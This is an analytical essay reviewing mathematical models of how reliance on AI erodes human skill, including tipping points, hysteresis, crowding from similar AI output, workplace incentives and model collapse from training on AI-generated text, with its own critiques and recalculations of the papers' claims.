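The bank could give the code to another supplier's agent. Interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described changing models often, sometimes because a new one had overtaken theirs within days. But if the bank could not afford to have people maintain the code, it would still depend on AI, though not on any particular company.

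Conversely, a small firm may have built its instructions, tests and fallback rules around one model, so that switching to another would take months, even though its staff could still do the work by hand. Such a firm is exposed to its supplier's changes even if it changes nothing itself. Interviewees reported that a supplier's model update could improve or damage a whole system overnight.

Measures against one kind of dependence may fail to reduce the other, or even increase it. A common protocol makes it easier to replace one company's agent with another's, but it also gives people more reason to use an agent. Two of the models that Patel and colleagues tested are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The bank could run such a model on its own computers even if its developer closed, but the bank would still need AI. To need AI less, it would have to keep people who understand the code,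 or have the code rewritten so that people could understand it.

Jansson mentions Minitel, a French online service that preceded the internet and may have delayed its spread in France. When people gave up Minitel, most moved to the internet rather than back to paper directories.

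## How reliance and skill affect each other in one user

Suppose a programmer at a bank hands most of her debugging to an AI agent. She gets less practice, so her unaided skill falls, and the next bug would take her longer to fix by hand than it would have a year earlier. The agent therefore saves her more time, even if it hasn't improved, so she hands over that bug too.

The user's reliance, meaning how much of the task she hands to AI, changes here, but adoption stays the same because she counts as one user throughout.

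The loop also depends on her adjusting her reliance as her skill changes. If she always fixed every second bug by hand, her skill would fall to some level and stay there. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model someone who repeats similar tasks and prove that, when the share of delegated work is fixed, the learner ends up with the same skill from any starting point. When learners delegate more whenever AI outperforms them, they can end up either with high skill, delegating almost nothing, or with low skill, delegating almost everything.

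### Krakauer's two equations

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models the loop for tools ranging from maps to language models. Krakauer calls a tool complementary if its users stay competent when they stop using it, and competitive if they become more dependent the more they use it. His earlier Nautilus essay, *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives the example of expert abacus users, who no longer need the abacus because they calculate on an imagined one.

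Competence in this model is unaided skill, written here as s, and runs from 0 to 1. Reliance, u, is the share of steps that the user hands to the tool. Skill changes according to

ds/dt = r(1 − u)(τ − s) − μus

Practising on the steps they do themselves raises users' skill towards a ceiling τ at rate r, while handing steps over lowers it at rate μ. Krakauer's baseline values are r = 1, μ = 1.2 and τ = 1. With these values, someone who always handed over half the steps would end up with a skill of about 0.45.

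Reliance changes too:

du/dt = βaσ(s_c − s)(1 − u) − (α(1 − a) + ε)u

Here a is the tool's availability, from 0 if the user can never reach it to 1 if it is always at hand. The function σ represents temptation, which is close to 0 for people whose skill is well above the threshold s_c (0.5) and close to 1 for people well below it. At a skill of 0.7 it is about 0.08, and at 0.3 about 0.92, so a small loss of skill near the threshold greatly increases the temptation to hand over more to the tool. The last term reduces reliance, mainly when the tool is unavailable.

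### Where skill collapses and where it returns

At an availability of 0.6, the model has two stable states. In one, users have a skill of 0.99 and hand over about 1% of the steps. In the other, their skill is 0.19 and they hand over 78%. The tipping point between them is at a skill of 0.67. So two people with the same tool and access can stay in different states because one learned the task before using the tool.

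Solving the equations with Krakauer's baseline values at other levels of availability gives the following.

| Availability | Skilled state | Dependent state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | Does not exist |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Just under 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | Does not exist | 0.04 |

In the model, as the tool gradually becomes more available, a well-trained user's skill falls only from 0.99 to 0.91 before collapsing when availability reaches about 0.87. A test of unaided skill shortly before the collapse would therefore give little warning. To recover, the user has to reduce availability to about 0.38, far below the level at which skill collapsed, so the model has hysteresis.

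An untrained user, whose skill starts near zero, becomes dependent at any availability above about 0.38. This is also the threshold for recovery, because below it no dependent state exists and everyone who practises becomes skilled.

Krakauer describes both thresholds more dramatically than his equations justify. He writes that for people with too little prior learning "even a modestly available tool drives competence to zero", but at an availability of 0.4 they end up with a skill of 0.37. He also says that recovery takes far more than abstaining from the tool. In the equations, abstaining is enough, because reliance then dies away and skill climbs back to its ceiling, but cutting availability from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't restore skill. If someone abstains and then returns to an availability of 0.6, their skill must pass the tipping point of 0.67 before they return, or it will fall again.

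The gap between the thresholds can also close. Krakauer adds a term for the effort of learning and maintaining a skill, which slows practice and erodes skill even without the tool. Above a critical value of this term, there is only one stable state at each level of tool availability, and skill declines smoothly as the tool becomes easier to reach. Learning the task before using the tool then gives no lasting protection.

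The order of teaching matters where prior learning protects people. Krakauer recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents. He predicts that two classes taught the same lessons in opposite orders would end up in opposite states.

### Why opaque tools defeat even experts

The ceiling τ is a tool's transparency, the fraction of its workings that a user can reconstruct. A map shows how places are connected, so a reader can rebuild much of it from memory. Satellite navigation gives instructions without showing how it calculated them. Krakauer estimates τ at 0.93 for a map and 0.25 for satellite navigation, but has no data for these values.

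If τ is below the temptation threshold of 0.5, practice can't stop any user from being tempted, so the skilled state disappears. Krakauer concludes that an opaque tool erodes competence "however skilled the user".

Krakauer partly builds this result into his calculation by capping each user's starting skill at the tool's transparency, so an expert navigator starts at 0.25 before using the device. Without that cap, the first equation would still produce the same result, because its practice term becomes negative when skill (s) exceeds transparency (τ). A taxi driver who found every route unaided would sink to 0.25, even though driving through streets doesn't make drivers forget them. Krakauer restricts the model to people who learn only through tools, which excludes an expert who learned the streets before buying the device.

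The ceiling would be more plausible if it applied only to what people learn from the tool. An expert could then keep her skill through ordinary practice, while a novice who had only followed instructions would learn little from them.

Krakauer's evidence for transparency is that map readers remember routes better than satellite navigation users with comparable exposure to the same routes. He argues that a simple "use it or lose it" rule would predict equal losses. But map readers have to plan the route themselves, and this lower reliance on the tool could explain the difference even if both tools had the same ceiling.

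In his scheme, a language model's place depends on how it is used. A user who reconstructs and checks an answer has to learn only one method, which is within what a person can absorb. A user who accepts answers uncritically would have to internalise the whole model to do without it, so the effective ceiling is almost zero. On this view, transparency depends as much on the user's habits as on the tool, and good habits could protect people from a tool that nobody understands.

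### Whether goal-setting can pass to the tool

In both equations, the person decides what the task is for. Krakauer separately argues that the tool can take over this role too. In his account, a task requires memory, operations such as calculating, and a policy. The policy selects the steps and the goal, and whoever supplies it is the agent.

Suppose a man doesn't know what he wants from retirement and asks an AI system to plan a good one. The AI is at least as good as he is at remembering facts and doing calculations, and better at choosing a goal and a way to reach it, so the task gets done fastest if the AI chooses the goal. He then becomes the AI's tool for reaching that goal, filling in the forms it tells him to fill in.

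According to Krakauer, the user can't take the role back because that would require learning the AI's model of goals and methods, which is far too large for one person. The paper's abstract calls the change irreversible, but the main text also uses the weaker phrase "difficult to reverse".

The argument assumes that the role goes to whoever finishes the task soonest, but the man may prefer to choose where he lives himself, even if it takes him a year. The argument also assumes that the goal is a fact to be discovered, but if it is a matter of taste, the AI may have to ask him.

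He also doesn't need to understand the AI to take back control, just as shareholders can dismiss a chief executive whose job none of them could do. But shareholders may dismiss a good chief executive, and the man could make a similar mistake. The more realistic worry seems to be that he could still overrule the AI at any time but might no longer be able to tell when he should.

### Which of Krakauer's predictions have weak support

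Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of his model and gives the lowest grade, "moderate", to three predictions. The first is bistability, for which the indirect evidence is that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and then rely on the autopilot more. The second is that the same person becomes more capable with a tool while becoming less capable without it, which studies have observed only over short periods. The third is that, beyond a certain task size, someone who has only partly internalised a tool does worse than if they had never used it.

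He grades the evidence that prior learning affects the collapse threshold as strong, but it comes from pilots, users of satellite navigation and abacus experts, who differ in much besides how well they had learned their tasks. The evidence for a threshold between two states also can't be stronger than the evidence that the two states exist. His table of evidence has no entry for the transfer of goal-setting.

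Krakauer notes that nobody has measured skill, reliance and prior learning together in one group of people. He proposes an experiment that makes a tool more available and then less available to the same people. If their skill recovered only at a much lower level of availability than the level at which it collapsed, that would be direct evidence of hysteresis.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, replace availability with the AI's capability, K, where 1 is the performance of a fully skilled person. In the notation used above, their equations are

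ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − u) − βsu

du/dt = u(1 − u)[γ(K − s) + δu]

The first equation again balances practice against forgetting, but learning now also requires existing skill, on the view that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. The small constant ε = 0.01 lets someone with no skill begin learning. In the second equation, people rely more on AI when it outperforms them, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The term δu represents social pressure, a simple form of imitation that grows with other people's average reliance. Frigerio and colleagues cite a population model in which the spread of AI use from person to person can itself produce two stable states.

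The name comes from ecology, where giving prey a richer food supply can destabilise the populations of both prey and predators. Here, AI is the resource that improves.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, repeating this 50 times at each of 50 values of K. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The researchers identify a K of about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, as a critical threshold.

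Their averaged equations have no such threshold. In the skilled state, s is 1 and u is 0. For any K below 1, if a few people start to use AI, social pressure is still tiny and everyone's skill exceeds K, so reliance shrinks again. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the skilled state becomes unstable only at K = 1, and attribute the lower figure to random variation, which pushes some simulated people past the tipping point.

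Random variation can't be the whole explanation, because the supplement also reports a threshold near 0.85 in the averaged equations. The outcome also depends on the starting point. The simulated people begin with an average skill of 0.8 and a reliance of 0.1. From there, the two printed equations lead to collapse even at K = 0.8, with no randomness. But a population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and a reliance of 0.02 stays skilled at K = 0.95. The simulations also include a setting for the scope of AI, the share of tasks it can do, which appears in neither equation.

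So 0.85 depends on more than the AI itself. The finding that the skilled state becomes more fragile as AI improves seems more robust. With the paper's baseline rates, the tipping point at K = 0.85 is at a skill of about 0.94 and a reliance of about 0.09, so a modest lapse is enough to start a collapse. Huang and Vishnoi prove a similar result. In their model, better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill, but the skilled state remains stable as long as AI is imperfect.

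K = 1 may matter more than 0.85. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's test scores by those of human experts, capped at 1. Across four tests, K averaged 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and newer models are more capable. GPT-4 had already reached 1 on a medical licensing exam. Taken literally, the equations would then give doctors no stable skilled state for that knowledge. But exams cover only part of a doctor's work, and the equations leave out reasons to keep a skill other than outperforming AI.

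### What the school test scores can show

Park and colleagues fitted their learning equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation has three parameters and accounts for 94.6% of the variation across 102 scores. They present this fit as validation of the model.

The fit uses internet adoption in place of delegation to AI. Adoption ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden in 2022, the last year of the data and the year ChatGPT appeared. Schools and societies changed in many other ways over those two decades, and Park and colleagues accept that they can't establish cause.

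The fit also leaves out half of the loop. It takes internet adoption from the data instead of using the second equation, so the scores can't show whether falling skill increases reliance or whether there is a threshold. The count of three parameters also understates what the fit needs, because it omits the starting score for each country, while the rival exponential model's count includes its 15 country intercepts. Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports their rates of decay but not bistability or critical thresholds.

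Calculators are a difficult case for the model. Park and colleagues say calculators are safe because they cover less than 1% of the thinking people do. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' skills. The model's equation can't produce an improvement, because in it, handing over work can only lower skill.

### How long recovery takes

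Park and colleagues compare human dependence on AI to Buchnera's loss of genes, and write that a society delegating to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They put the time scale at 1/(αε), which is 2,000 time units at their learning rate of α = 0.05 and with ε = 0.01.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop using AI, u is 0 and the equation becomes ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s). The time needed to go from no skill to one half is

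t = ∫₀^½ ds / [α(s + ε)(1 − s)]

Since 1/[(s + ε)(1 − s)] equals [1/(s + ε) + 1/(1 − s)]/(1 + ε), the integral is

t = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, or 92 time units instead of 2,000.

The longer figure is the time skill would take to grow from 0 to 1 at its initial speed. But growth speeds up, because each bit of skill makes the next easier to learn. A later section of the same paper gives 77.8 time units, close to the equation's result for a start at 0.01 instead of 0.

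Recovery is also not much slower than the loss. At the baseline forgetting rate of β = 0.03, someone who delegates everything takes about 153 time units to fall from full skill to 0.01. If those 153 units were a decade, getting back to one half would take about five years of practice.

If ε were a hundred times smaller, perhaps because most of the teachers had retired, starting again would be harder, but recovery from zero would take only about twice as long. Recovery would fail to begin only if ε were exactly zero.

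Half of full skill may not be enough, though. If AI then became available again at K = 0.85, it would still outperform people, and they would rely on it again. To get past the tipping point at 0.94, they would need to practise for about 146 time units. An employer or a school might lose patience and stop before then, but that would not prove recovery was impossible.

### AI failures and compulsory practice

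Unreliable AI forces people to practise. In Park and colleagues' simulations at K = 0.9, average skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails. If the AI is unavailable in a quarter of the time steps, skill ends at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high. But 0.346 is still low, and people have to work at that skill level whenever the AI fails.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how much to involve its workers. The workers learn from useful AI output as well as from doing the task alone, so more AI failures don't always help them learn. If the AI never works, they have little output to learn from, and if it never fails, they get little practice doing the task themselves. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has to keep its workers more involved to maintain their skill, even though this slows current production.

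Requiring people to practice without AI has a similar effect to AI failures, but doesn't take them by surprise. In simulations by Park and colleagues, average skill ends at 0.305 instead of 0.159 when people must do 20% of tasks without AI. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, and elsewhere say that such a rule preserves "the majority of human capability". But the simulated people start at about 0.8, so the rule prevents less than a quarter of the loss. The result is also below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. Skill ended above that threshold only under the strictest rule tested, 40% practice, where it was 0.528.

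People could also use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. If AI takes over only one and people put all the freed time into the other, total skill ends up slightly higher than without AI. If AI becomes capable at both, both skills collapse. Their version has no third skill, so it can't show whether people would keep finding new ones to learn.

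### Why a rational worker might accept losing skill

In the models so far, people respond to how well AI performs today and ignore what happens to their skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that even a fully informed worker may choose to lose skill, because the gains from using AI come before the loss.

In their model, a worker's output is

(1 − u)s + (A + Bs − cu)u

The first part is the work done by hand. In the second part, A is what AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and B is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. Routine report drafting has a high A and a low B. Advising a client on strategy has a low A and a high B, because only an experienced consultant knows what to ask. The term cu reflects that people hand the easiest tasks to AI first.

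Skill moves towards 1 − u at rate k, so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half their skill. Suppose A, B and c are all 1 and k is 0.3 a year. A worker who discounts future output at 10% a year does best with u = 0.125. A manager who expects to leave in three years has an effective discount rate of about 33% and would set u at 0.26.

| Who decides | AI use | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Worker's lifetime value |
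|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Worker | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| Manager | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9.97 |

The last column adds up all future output, discounted at the worker's rate. If the worker decides, output rises by 11% at first, stays above its old level for about seven years and then settles slightly below it. She accepts the later losses because she values the early gains more. A survey that found her less skilled and less productive after ten years would not show that she had made a mistake.

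If the manager decides, the early gains are larger, but so are the losses, and the manager will have left before most of the losses occur. The worker ends up worse off than if AI had never existed, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. In their model, workers who choose for themselves never fall into it, because they could have chosen not to use AI. In this example, the trapped worker loses a quarter of her skill but is only 0.3% worse off over her lifetime.

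In one example with B = 1.3, a manager with the same three-year horizon sets AI use at 0.26, while the worker would choose 0.14. The manager's choice lowers the worker's long-run skill to 0.75, compared with 0.86 under the worker's own choice.

Workers may also value their skill for reasons that don't affect the firm's output. A software engineer in a city with many employers can take her skill to another firm, so she has a reason to resist a workflow that erodes it. If she works in a company town, she has less reason and less power to resist.

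### Whether losing skill makes AI more attractive

Krakauer's model and the model by Park and colleagues both assume that people rely on AI more as their skill falls. In Caosun and Aral's model, whether they do depends on B. If B is below 1, less skilled workers gain more from AI, so they use it more and lose more skill, which is the same reinforcing feedback as in the other models. If B is above 1, skilled workers gain more, so a worker who loses skill gets less out of AI, uses it less and recovers her skill. This opposing feedback brings everyone with the same potential to the same skill level.

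Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps less skilled or more skilled people more. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites experiments in writing, coding and customer support in which less skilled workers gained more, and experiments in debating and mathematics in which more able students gained more. The loop between reliance and skill may therefore keep people dependent on AI in some kinds of work but correct itself in others.

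When B is far enough below 1, Caosun and Aral find two stable states even among workers who look ahead. In their example, workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill hand all their work to AI and lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. The threshold is higher when a manager with a shorter horizon sets the policy, so a junior worker just above the original threshold could lose all her skill under the manager's policy but become an expert under her own. A firm that lets this happen may later have nobody to promote.

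At k = 0.3, a worker who stops using AI regains half the lost skill in about 2.3 years, compared with centuries in Park and colleagues' model. The rates are uncertain. Caosun and Aral assume that people forget as fast as they recover, but Krakauer fitted a curve to a review of 53 studies of unused skills and found that half of the eventual loss in cognitive skills happens within about 48 days. In Caosun and Aral's learning equation, beginners improve fastest, while in Park and colleagues' they improve slowest. Whether a person with almost no skill can easily start again depends on which assumption fits the task.

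Firms can change B by changing how people use the same AI. A law firm can have its associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version, so the final document reflects their judgement. This slows them down at first, so managers focused on short-term results tend to avoid it. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses to how skilled their staff are several years later.

The paper also acknowledges that its model leaves out AI tutors, because it assumes AI use always reduces skill, and that it doesn't count new skills such as designing systems or judging AI output. A worker who loses fluency in a programming language might gain more from these new skills than she loses.

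Output can also fall without any loss of skill. In Aouad and colleagues' model, people choose how much effort to put in without knowing whether the AI will fail. If its good answers improve but it fails just as often, people may put in less effort and so have less to fall back on when it fails. Under some conditions, this lowers average output. Since these workers have lost no skill, a more reliable AI would help them but retraining would not.

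## How AI use spreads when people copy what works

Many people choose how to work by watching others. Seeing a colleague finish a report in half the time with a chatbot is a reason to try one. This copying links changes in people's skills that would otherwise happen separately. One person's choice to use a chatbot can also reduce what others earn, because a magazine, for example, has less use for the tenth story from the same chatbot than for the first.

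In October 2026, Frigerio and colleagues combined copying, the loss of unaided skill and crowding in a single model.

### Earnings, skill and copying

Everyone in the model works either alone or with AI. Someone with unaided skill s earns b_h·s alone and b_a − c·x with AI, where x is the share of people using AI. b_h is what a fully skilled person earns alone, b_a is what the first AI user earns, and c is how much crowding reduces an AI user's earnings once everyone uses AI.

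In the main example, b_h is 1 and c is 0.25. If b_a is 0.6, the first AI user earns 0.6, but each person earns only 0.35 when everyone uses AI.

Skill changes with practice:

ds/dt = ε(1 − s) when working alone

ds/dt = ε(η − s) when using AI

Here ε is how fast skill adapts, and η is the skill that remains after long use of AI. In the main example η is 0, so people who never work without AI eventually lose all their skill.

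From time to time, each person compares earnings with someone chosen at random. If the two work differently, the first person switches to the other's method with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (the other's earnings − own earnings)))

where β sets how strongly people respond to earnings. Frigerio and colleagues mostly use a low value, 0.5. Someone who meets a person earning 0.2 more then switches 52.5% of the time, and someone who meets a person earning 0.2 less still switches 47.5% of the time. People therefore change methods often, and earnings only tilt the balance. They also switch occasionally without comparing at all.

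People can see what others earn but not how skilled they are. An AI user with a skill of 0.2 may copy an expert who earns 0.95 without AI, and then earn only 0.2. An expert who copies an AI user earns as much as that user, because earnings with AI don't depend on skill. This makes it harder to stop using AI than to start, and Lambiotte finds that a population returns to working without AI only if people who stop using it relearn enough before they switch again.

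### When skill loss outweighs crowding

If adoption stays at x for long enough, average skill settles at 1 − (1 − η)x. Suppose for now that people who work alone have this average skill. AI's advantage over working alone is then

b_a − c·x − b_h[1 − (1 − η)x] = (b_a − b_h) + [b_h(1 − η) − c]x

This has the same form as the linear model of the accountants, g + r·e. The advantage when nobody uses AI, g, is now b_a − b_h, and the effect of changed surroundings, r, is b_h(1 − η) − c. Adoption reinforces itself if

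b_h(1 − η) > c

The left side is how much the earnings of people who work alone fall when everyone's skill drops to its lowest level. The right side is how much AI users lose to crowding.

Without random switching, no adoption and full adoption are both stable when b_a lies between b_h·η + c and b_h, which in the main example means between 0.25 and 1. At b_a = 0.6, the tipping point is 0.4/0.75, or about 53% adoption, if average skill has had time to adjust. A profession that starts with less skill can tip into full adoption from a lower share of users.

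If crowding is stronger than skill loss, the two methods can coexist. With c = 1.2 and b_a = 1.1, adoption settles at 50%, because using AI works better than working alone below that level and worse above it.

Where full adoption and no adoption are both stable, people earn less under full adoption because b_a is below b_h. At b_a = 0.6, they earn 0.35 instead of 1, but nobody gains at first by giving up AI, because a person with no skill earns nothing without it. If b_a is above 1, AI outperforms even a fully skilled person and spreads for that reason.

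The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI benefits everyone equally. If AI users instead gain an extra B for each unit of their own skill, much as in Caosun and Aral's model, the condition for adoption to reinforce itself becomes (b_h − B)(1 − η) > c. With b_h = 1, η = 0 and c = 0.25, adoption no longer reinforces itself once B exceeds 0.75.

### How far the benefit must fall

Frigerio and colleagues also let a few people switch at random, at a rate of 0.002 in the model's units of time. As AI slowly improves from a low starting point, adoption stays low until the benefit, b_a, reaches about 0.925, when a small further improvement makes adoption jump to nearly everyone. If AI then becomes less useful, adoption stays high until b_a drops to about 0.325, which is about 65% below the level that set off the jump.

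Without random switching, the two thresholds would be 1 and 0.25. A few people who always try the less common method make it easier for others to change, so even a little experimentation noticeably narrows the range between the thresholds.

These figures still rest on the assumption that people who work alone are only as skilled as the average person. That is roughly right if everyone switches between working alone and using AI every few days, but someone who has worked alone for a year has had far more practice than someone who has used AI for that long.

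Suppose half the population uses AI, so average skill is 0.5. If skills adapt about as fast as people change methods, people who work alone average 0.75 and AI users average 0.25, because continued practice partly protects those who work alone from the general decline. A person who works alone then earns 0.75 rather than 0.5, so AI has to offer more to be worth copying.

The timescale ratio, ρ, measures how fast skills adapt compared with how often people change whether they use AI. The skill gap between the two groups is (1 − η)ρ/(1 + ρ), and the condition for self-reinforcement becomes

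b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) > c

At ρ = 1, the left side falls from 1 to 0.5. After subtracting 0.25 for crowding, the net reinforcing effect falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the two thresholds move much closer together.

| Version of the model | Adoption jumps up at b_a of | Adoption falls back at b_a of |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill, no random switching | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average skill, slight random switching | 0.925 | 0.325 |
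| Each person's own skill, ρ near 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Simulations of 4,000 people with individual skill levels closely matched the last row. In both the simulations and the theory, the gap between the thresholds disappears when ρ reaches about 2.8.

Krakauer estimates that half of the eventual loss in cognitive skills happens within about 48 days, which allows a rough conversion into days. If half the population uses AI, ρ = 1 corresponds to people staying with one method for about four and a half months on average. The gap closes when they stay for a little over a year. The conversion assumes that people relearn a skill as fast as they forget it, and many may not.

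The theory also assumes that people respond only weakly to earnings, so they switch methods almost at random. In the model, long spells with one method happen because skills adapt quickly compared with this switching. An office where everyone keeps using AI because the employer requires it would also have long spells, but the model doesn't cover that cause.

### The same average with different people

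Weaker lock-in has a drawback. When people stay with one method for a long time, the population can divide into experts and people who can hardly work without AI.

Frigerio and colleagues compared populations with about 40% adoption and an average skill of about 0.6. According to their formula for the distribution of skill, about two thirds of people have a skill between 0.52 and 0.68 at ρ = 0.03. At ρ = 3, about 46% have a skill above 0.9 and 27% below 0.1. These populations would look the same in a survey that reported only adoption and average skill.

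Whether it is better to have a few experts or reasonable skill across the whole staff depends on the work. During an AI outage, a hospital with a few excellent diagnosticians could send them the hardest cases, while a school with one teacher in each classroom would be better off if every teacher could manage reasonably well.

The division requires a mixture of people who use AI and people who don't. In the comparison, strong crowding (c = 1.2) kept this mixture stable. When nearly everyone uses AI, nearly everyone has lost skill, and few experts remain to form a separate group. If people stay with one method for longer, a population that would otherwise have settled on a single method can therefore become divided.

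Researchers could test this part of the model without knowing ρ. Once adoption and skills have settled, the skill gap between the two groups should equal the variance of skill across the whole population divided by (1 − η)x(1 − x). Researchers could check this with a single survey that records people's AI use and tests their skill without AI, if they know how much skill people keep under long-term AI use.

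Keeping people in practice while they use AI avoids the trade-off, because it raises η. The main example has only one stable state at every level of benefit if long-term AI users keep at least 73% of full skill, or at least 47% when ρ is 1. Keeping people in practice also limits how far apart the two groups can get. An AI tool that prompts a programmer to find the faulty line before it offers a fix might keep her in practice, if she doesn't switch to a quicker tool.

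### Evidence that AI output is alike

Crowding depends on whether people who use AI produce similar work. According to Frigerio and colleagues, Doshi and Hauser found in a 2024 experiment that access to AI improved people's short stories, especially those of less creative writers, but made the stories more similar.

Later models still show the pattern. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad, 2026) compared ideas from three frontier language models with ideas from people working without AI on short stories, marketing slogans and new uses for everyday objects. Each model's ideas were more alike than the people's ideas were. The test used the models' unedited ideas, and people who edit or reject an AI's suggestions might produce more varied work. Changing how the models generated ideas also made the ideas less alike, so the similarity depends partly on design.

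One cause may be the effort of describing exactly what you want. In the mathematical model of *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), people describe their preferences imprecisely to an AI, which fills in the rest from what is typical. If everyone uses AI, the results vary less than people's preferences do, and the variation shrinks further as precise instructions take more effort. For example, a couple who ask for "a short wedding speech" may accept a conventional one because explaining their sense of humour would take too long.

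In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that large language models also make people express themselves and think more alike. The paper is an opinion article, and a change in how people think is harder to establish than a similarity between stories.

Similarity matters only where people value originality. Two accountants who produce identical tax returns from identical records have both done their job, so c is close to zero and crowding does not restrain adoption. Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons by Charness and Grieco, in which AI scored higher than people on closed, structured tasks but lower on open-ended ones. AI may therefore offer a high benefit with little crowding in structured work.

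### Why varied output can make adoption harder to reverse

If AI produced more varied stories, writers who used it would compete less with one another. Frigerio and colleagues show that this could also make high adoption more persistent.

They sort output into categories and suppose that people working alone spread their work evenly over all of them. AI output overlaps more if it falls into fewer categories. The crowding strength is c = ωd, where ω is the cost of producing the same kind of thing as a competitor and d is

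d = (sum of the squared shares of AI output in each category) − 1/(number of categories)

Suppose there are eight kinds of plot and AI stories are spread evenly over four of them. The squared shares sum to 1/4, so d is 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125. With ω = 2, crowding is 0.25, as in the main example. If AI stories become roughly as varied as an even spread over between five and six kinds of plot, d falls to 0.05 and crowding to 0.10.

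At ρ = 1, this lowers the threshold at which adoption falls back, from 0.79 to 0.65, but barely changes the threshold at which it jumps up, from 0.96 to 0.95. When few people use AI, their stories rarely compete with one another, so the variety of those stories matters little. Crowding has its full effect when nearly everyone uses AI, and reducing it then makes using AI better than working alone at a lower basic benefit.

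This finding is a weak argument against more varied AI. People keep using AI partly because it now serves them better, and readers also gain from varied stories. Frigerio and colleagues caution that they hold everything else fixed, although a change in variety could also alter how useful AI is or how much people value originality. The finding still shows that a measure that reduces sameness may not help people return to working alone.

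Crowding may also not grow in proportion to adoption. According to Frigerio and colleagues, Azad's estimates suggest that it rises quickly at first and then levels off. They represent this by replacing c·x with c·xᵅ, where α is less than 1. If α = 1/2, c = 1.2 and b_a = 1.28, again with b_h = 1 and η = 0, adoption can settle at 10% or at 100%, with a tipping point at about 78%. This assumes no random switching and average skill for everyone. The simple condition would have ruled out two stable states here, because c is greater than b_h(1 − η).

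Low adoption may be less safe than it looks, even where crowding is severe. Once a tenth of the population uses AI, much of the value of being different is gone. Further adoption adds less to crowding but keeps reducing skill.

### AI output in the training data

AI output can also damage later AI models. Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, which now includes text from earlier models. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls this niche construction, because models help produce the informational world that later models learn from. If many websites repeat an AI's mistake about a town's history, a later model can predict those sites' text well by repeating the mistake.

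Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained on earlier models' output. Rare material disappears first. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, ask what happens if AI gets worse as more people use it. In their model, two people share a project, and each can work by hand, use AI or do nothing.

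With one set of the paper's values, working by hand takes an effort of 2 and makes a contribution worth 4.5, which the partners share equally. If everyone works by hand, each partner gets 2.5 after effort. Using AI takes an effort of 1.5, but an AI contribution is worth 4.5 − m·x, where m is the strength of model collapse, here 2.

The first person to use AI gets 3 instead of 2.5, so others copy them. Once half of people use AI, an AI contribution is worth 3.5. An AI user then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 as their half of the drop in the contribution's value, so nobody else has a reason to switch. Their partner also loses 0.5, so everyone gets 2.25 on average, less than the 2.5 they got before AI existed.

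Baumann and colleagues prove that this holds whenever people would have done the task anyway and some still do it by hand in the final mixture. In that mixture, people who work by hand earn as much as AI users but less than they used to, because some of their partners now contribute less. A stable division of labour between people and AI therefore doesn't prove that both sides benefit. In this example, a small amount of AI use would have helped, and 12.5% would have been best.

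In the model, however, AI that does work nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings, leaves people better off even if its quality declines.

Reducing the damage only partly can make matters worse. Halving m to 1 makes AI attractive enough that everyone uses it, so an AI contribution is again worth 3.5 and each person gets 2. If m fell to 0.4, everyone would still use AI, but each would get 2.6 and be better off than without it. Baumann and colleagues recommend labelling AI-generated text and keeping it out of training data where possible. In their model, a partly successful effort could leave people worse off than no effort at all, unless something else limited the use of AI.

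Habits can spread the problem from one kind of work to another. In an extended version of the model, people divide their time between routine work, where AI helps, and creative work, where it does harm, and they have to use the same method for both. With the paper's values, as routine work grows from none to 56% of people's time, adoption rises from 40% to 100% and the loss from AI rises from 0.12 to 0.75 per person. If routine work takes up more than 62.5% of their time, people without AI would do no work, and AI becomes a clear gain. Having to use one method for everything is an extreme assumption, but weaker habits gave similar results.

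None of this is lock-in, because there is only one stable state, as in the example based on Hila's dilemma. A charge on AI use would therefore work only while it was in place. In the model, the quality of AI also depends only on how many people use it now, so it recovers as soon as they stop. In reality, text stays online for years, so later users could inherit a worse AI even after adoption had fallen, but the lower quality would give them less reason to use it.

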